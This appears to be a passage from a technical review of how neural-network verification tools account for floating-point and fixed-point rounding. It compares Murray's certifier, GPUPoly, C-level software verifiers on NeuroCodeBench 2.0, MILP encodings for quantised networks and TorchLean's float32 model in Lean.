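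The two tools proved different properties. GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel separately, so Murray gave it a cube that fits inside the round region used by the other certifier. This smaller region should have made GPUPoly's task easier, but training that keeps $L$ small suits Murray's method particularly well. GPUPoly took between 92 and 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

### Normalisation is outside the guarantee

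Setting $D_0 = 0$ assumes that the network receives exactly the vector in the certificate. Any rounding during normalisation happens before that point, so Murray's theorem does not cover it. For HIGGS, the radius of 0.1 is in standardised units, and the certificate does not cover how the program converted the original measurements.

Even image pixels need rounding, because only 0 and 1 among the 256 possible values of $k/255$ have an exact binary form. If the program divides by 255 in float32, the rounding error is at most about $3\times10^{-8}$ per pixel and less than $10^{-6}$ for a whole MNIST image. An engineer could certify a radius of 0.300002 to cover every image that was within 0.3 of the original before rounding.

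The recurrence can also start with a positive $D_0$. Murray does this for computers that replace subnormal inputs with zero, and the same idea should work for normalisation. For property 1 of ACAS Xu, the float32 conversion changes each input by at most about $1.4\times10^{-7}$, so $D_0 = \sqrt5\times1.4\times10^{-7} \approx 3.1\times10^{-7}$ would be enough.

Murray's robustness test doesn't suit property 1, which covers a large box rather than a small region around one input. But the error recurrence needs only a limit on the length of the input vector, and no vector in this box is longer than 1.21. An engineer could calculate the largest possible error in the clear-of-conflict score, $E$, then use an ordinary sound verifier to prove that the score is at most $1500 - E$.

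Whether this works depends on the weights. For a rough illustration, ignore the biases and suppose that each of the seven weight matrices has spectral norm 2, and still does when its entries are replaced by their absolute values. The bound on $E$ is then about 1.2 points, which would usually be acceptable. If the norms are 5 instead, the bound is about 750 points, and the proof would probably fail even though the true rounding error might be tiny.

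### Verifying the program's source code

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. FMIPVerify, published by Yang and colleagues in 2024, includes rounding in a mixed-integer program but does not verify the code itself. According to Murray, it represents the floating-point calculation by intervals of real numbers. Its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

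Software verifiers analyse source code. They were developed for ordinary programs, and many can reason about floating-point operations bit by bit. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino and colleagues used existing tools to translate trained networks into C. Each file contains the network, the permitted inputs and a call to an error function that runs if the output violates the property. The verifier must prove that no permitted input reaches that call. The C code fixes the order of every addition, which an ONNX file does not.

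Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 such programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half satisfy their property. For functions with one input, Manino and colleagues found the correct answer by trying every float32 number. They designed many of the other programs so that the answer was known in advance.

They also translated 333 queries from the annual neural-network competition and rechecked the reported counterexamples by running the C code. For 2 of the 208 properties with counterexamples, none of the reported inputs caused a violation in C, so they removed both from the benchmark. For properties reported as true, they had to trust verifiers that reason about real numbers, so a few of those labels may be wrong for the C program.

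Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

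On average, a tool answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly. ESBMC gave the most correct answers among the tools that made no mistakes. (Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, but they ran it with its standard competition settings.)

The tools did best on small pieces of code. They solved 42% of the queries about single layers with 2 to 10 values, but only 3% of those about reinforcement-learning networks from the competition, where CBMC gave all the correct answers. No tool solved any query about the three networks that estimate probability densities. Manino and colleagues put the tools' limit at roughly 64 to 512 neurons, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300, would be difficult to verify at best.

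The C standard does not specify exactly how mathematical functions such as the exponential should round, so a verifier has to assume a result or return no answer. Manino and colleagues eliminated almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs by supplying source code for these functions from the MUSL library. With the same code, CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more queries, but most of their answers were wrong. ReLU networks avoid the problem because they need only multiplication, addition and comparison.

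Progress has been uneven. An early version of the benchmark exposed an unnoticed error in ESBMC, and its developers reduced the number of wrong answers from 295 to zero by 2024. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 programs correctly but got 10 wrong. The 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

### Integer networks

Many small devices run quantised networks, which store weights and values as low-precision integers, such as 8-bit integers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats the real-number, float32 and integer versions of a network as different interpretations of the same description, each defining its own function.

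In fixed-point arithmetic, an integer $q$ with $F$ fractional bits stands for $q/2^F$. With two fractional bits, for example, 6.125 is multiplied by 4 to give 24.5, then rounded down to 24, which stands for 6. The rounding errors can be much larger than in float32. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) includes an example of a neuron with four inputs whose output is 4.402 in ordinary arithmetic but 4.25 in 8-bit fixed point.

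Integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions makes no difference unless something overflows. The program can add up all the products in a wider format and round the total once. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold more than 100,000 products. Order matters again if a program clips every intermediate result to the 8-bit range. For example, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 if the addition is done first, because 200 is clipped to 127, but gives 100 if the subtraction is done first. Exact integer sums also explain how converting to 8-bit integers could make the outputs match on all the Raspberry Pi devices and libraries that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested.

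Earlier verifiers for fixed-point networks passed every bit to an SMT solver, which was slow. Mistry and colleagues describe the same calculation as a mixed-integer linear program. Rounding $v/2^F$ down to an integer $y$, for example, can be written as

$$2^F y \;\le\; v \;\le\; 2^F y + 2^F - 1, \qquad y \in \mathbb{Z}.$$

The tool was about ten times as fast as the SMT methods on most of the queries that both could solve, and it solved more queries on most benchmarks. The property it checks includes the conversion of each input from floating point to fixed point, so the proof also covers that rounding step. However, the tool relies on Gurobi, whose tolerances remain even when the network is described exactly.

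Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) instead ask whether a quantised network gives the same label as the original. Their method calculates the network's highest possible confidence on an input where the two disagree. The running system can then treat any answer below that confidence as suspect and correct it. Murray classes this work with methods that assume real arithmetic for both networks, so rounding in the original float32 program would still need a separate allowance.

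### A float32 model in a proof assistant

The methods above all depend on a description of the computer's arithmetic. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) puts that description inside the proof assistant Lean. A user defines a network once and can then interpret it with real numbers, intervals or float32. The float32 version, IEEE32Exec, defines the basic operations bit by bit, including subnormals, infinities and NaN. George and colleagues proved that each of these operations gives the exact result rounded to float32, as long as no infinity or NaN occurs.

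This lets users prove theorems about a float32 network and run the same definition, but execution is extremely slow. In one experiment, a short search for errors in a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

TorchLean's verification results so far are modest. On 30 robustness queries for digit classifiers, its interval bounds proved none and its linear bounds proved 6. An external program proposed proofs for 13, but George and colleagues count such results only after Lean has replayed and checked them. The replay uses Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which cannot be reasoned about in Lean's logic, so the six results are not float32 theorems of the kind IEEE32Exec allows.

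TorchLean can also run networks on a GPU. George and colleagues list as an assumption, without proof, that the GPU's results match their definitions. This assumption covers the rounding mode and the order of additions.

### What each method assumes about the machine

| Method | Arithmetic covered | Order of additions | Still to be checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray's certifier | float32 or float64, rounded to nearest | any | normalisation, special GPU routines |
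| GPUPoly | float32 or float64 | any, according to its developers | normalisation |
| Software verifiers | float32 operations in the C code | as written in the code | compiler, processor, mathematical functions |
| Mistry and colleagues | fixed-point integers | any, if intermediate sums do not overflow | Gurobi's tolerances |
| TorchLean's float32 model | float32 | as defined in Lean | agreement with the processor or GPU |

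Murray's assumption about the order of additions is the easiest to satisfy, since it allows a library to divide a sum among any number of cores. Murray's Rocq proof fixes one order, but the error bound it uses is a standard result that holds for every order. Software verification is stricter, because a compiler option that allows reordering, such as GCC's `-ffast-math`, can produce a program that no longer matches the C code in the proof.

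Murray found that TensorFlow uses flush-to-zero in float32 and offers no supported way to turn it off. Covering this behaviour increases the error allowance for each operation from $2^{-150}$ to $2^{-126}$, which is still negligible. Murray has not checked this extension in Rocq.

Reduced precision on GPUs is a bigger obstacle. If a library silently uses TF32 for a float32 multiplication, a certificate calculated with float32's unit roundoff no longer applies. Using TF32's unit roundoff, which is the same as float16's, for every operation would probably make the bounds useless, as in Murray's float16 tests. Such hardware often multiplies low-precision numbers but adds the products in float32, so a bound that treats the two steps separately could be much tighter. Murray leaves this to future work. Until then, an engineer relying on a float32 certificate has to confirm that the deployed library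 uses float32.
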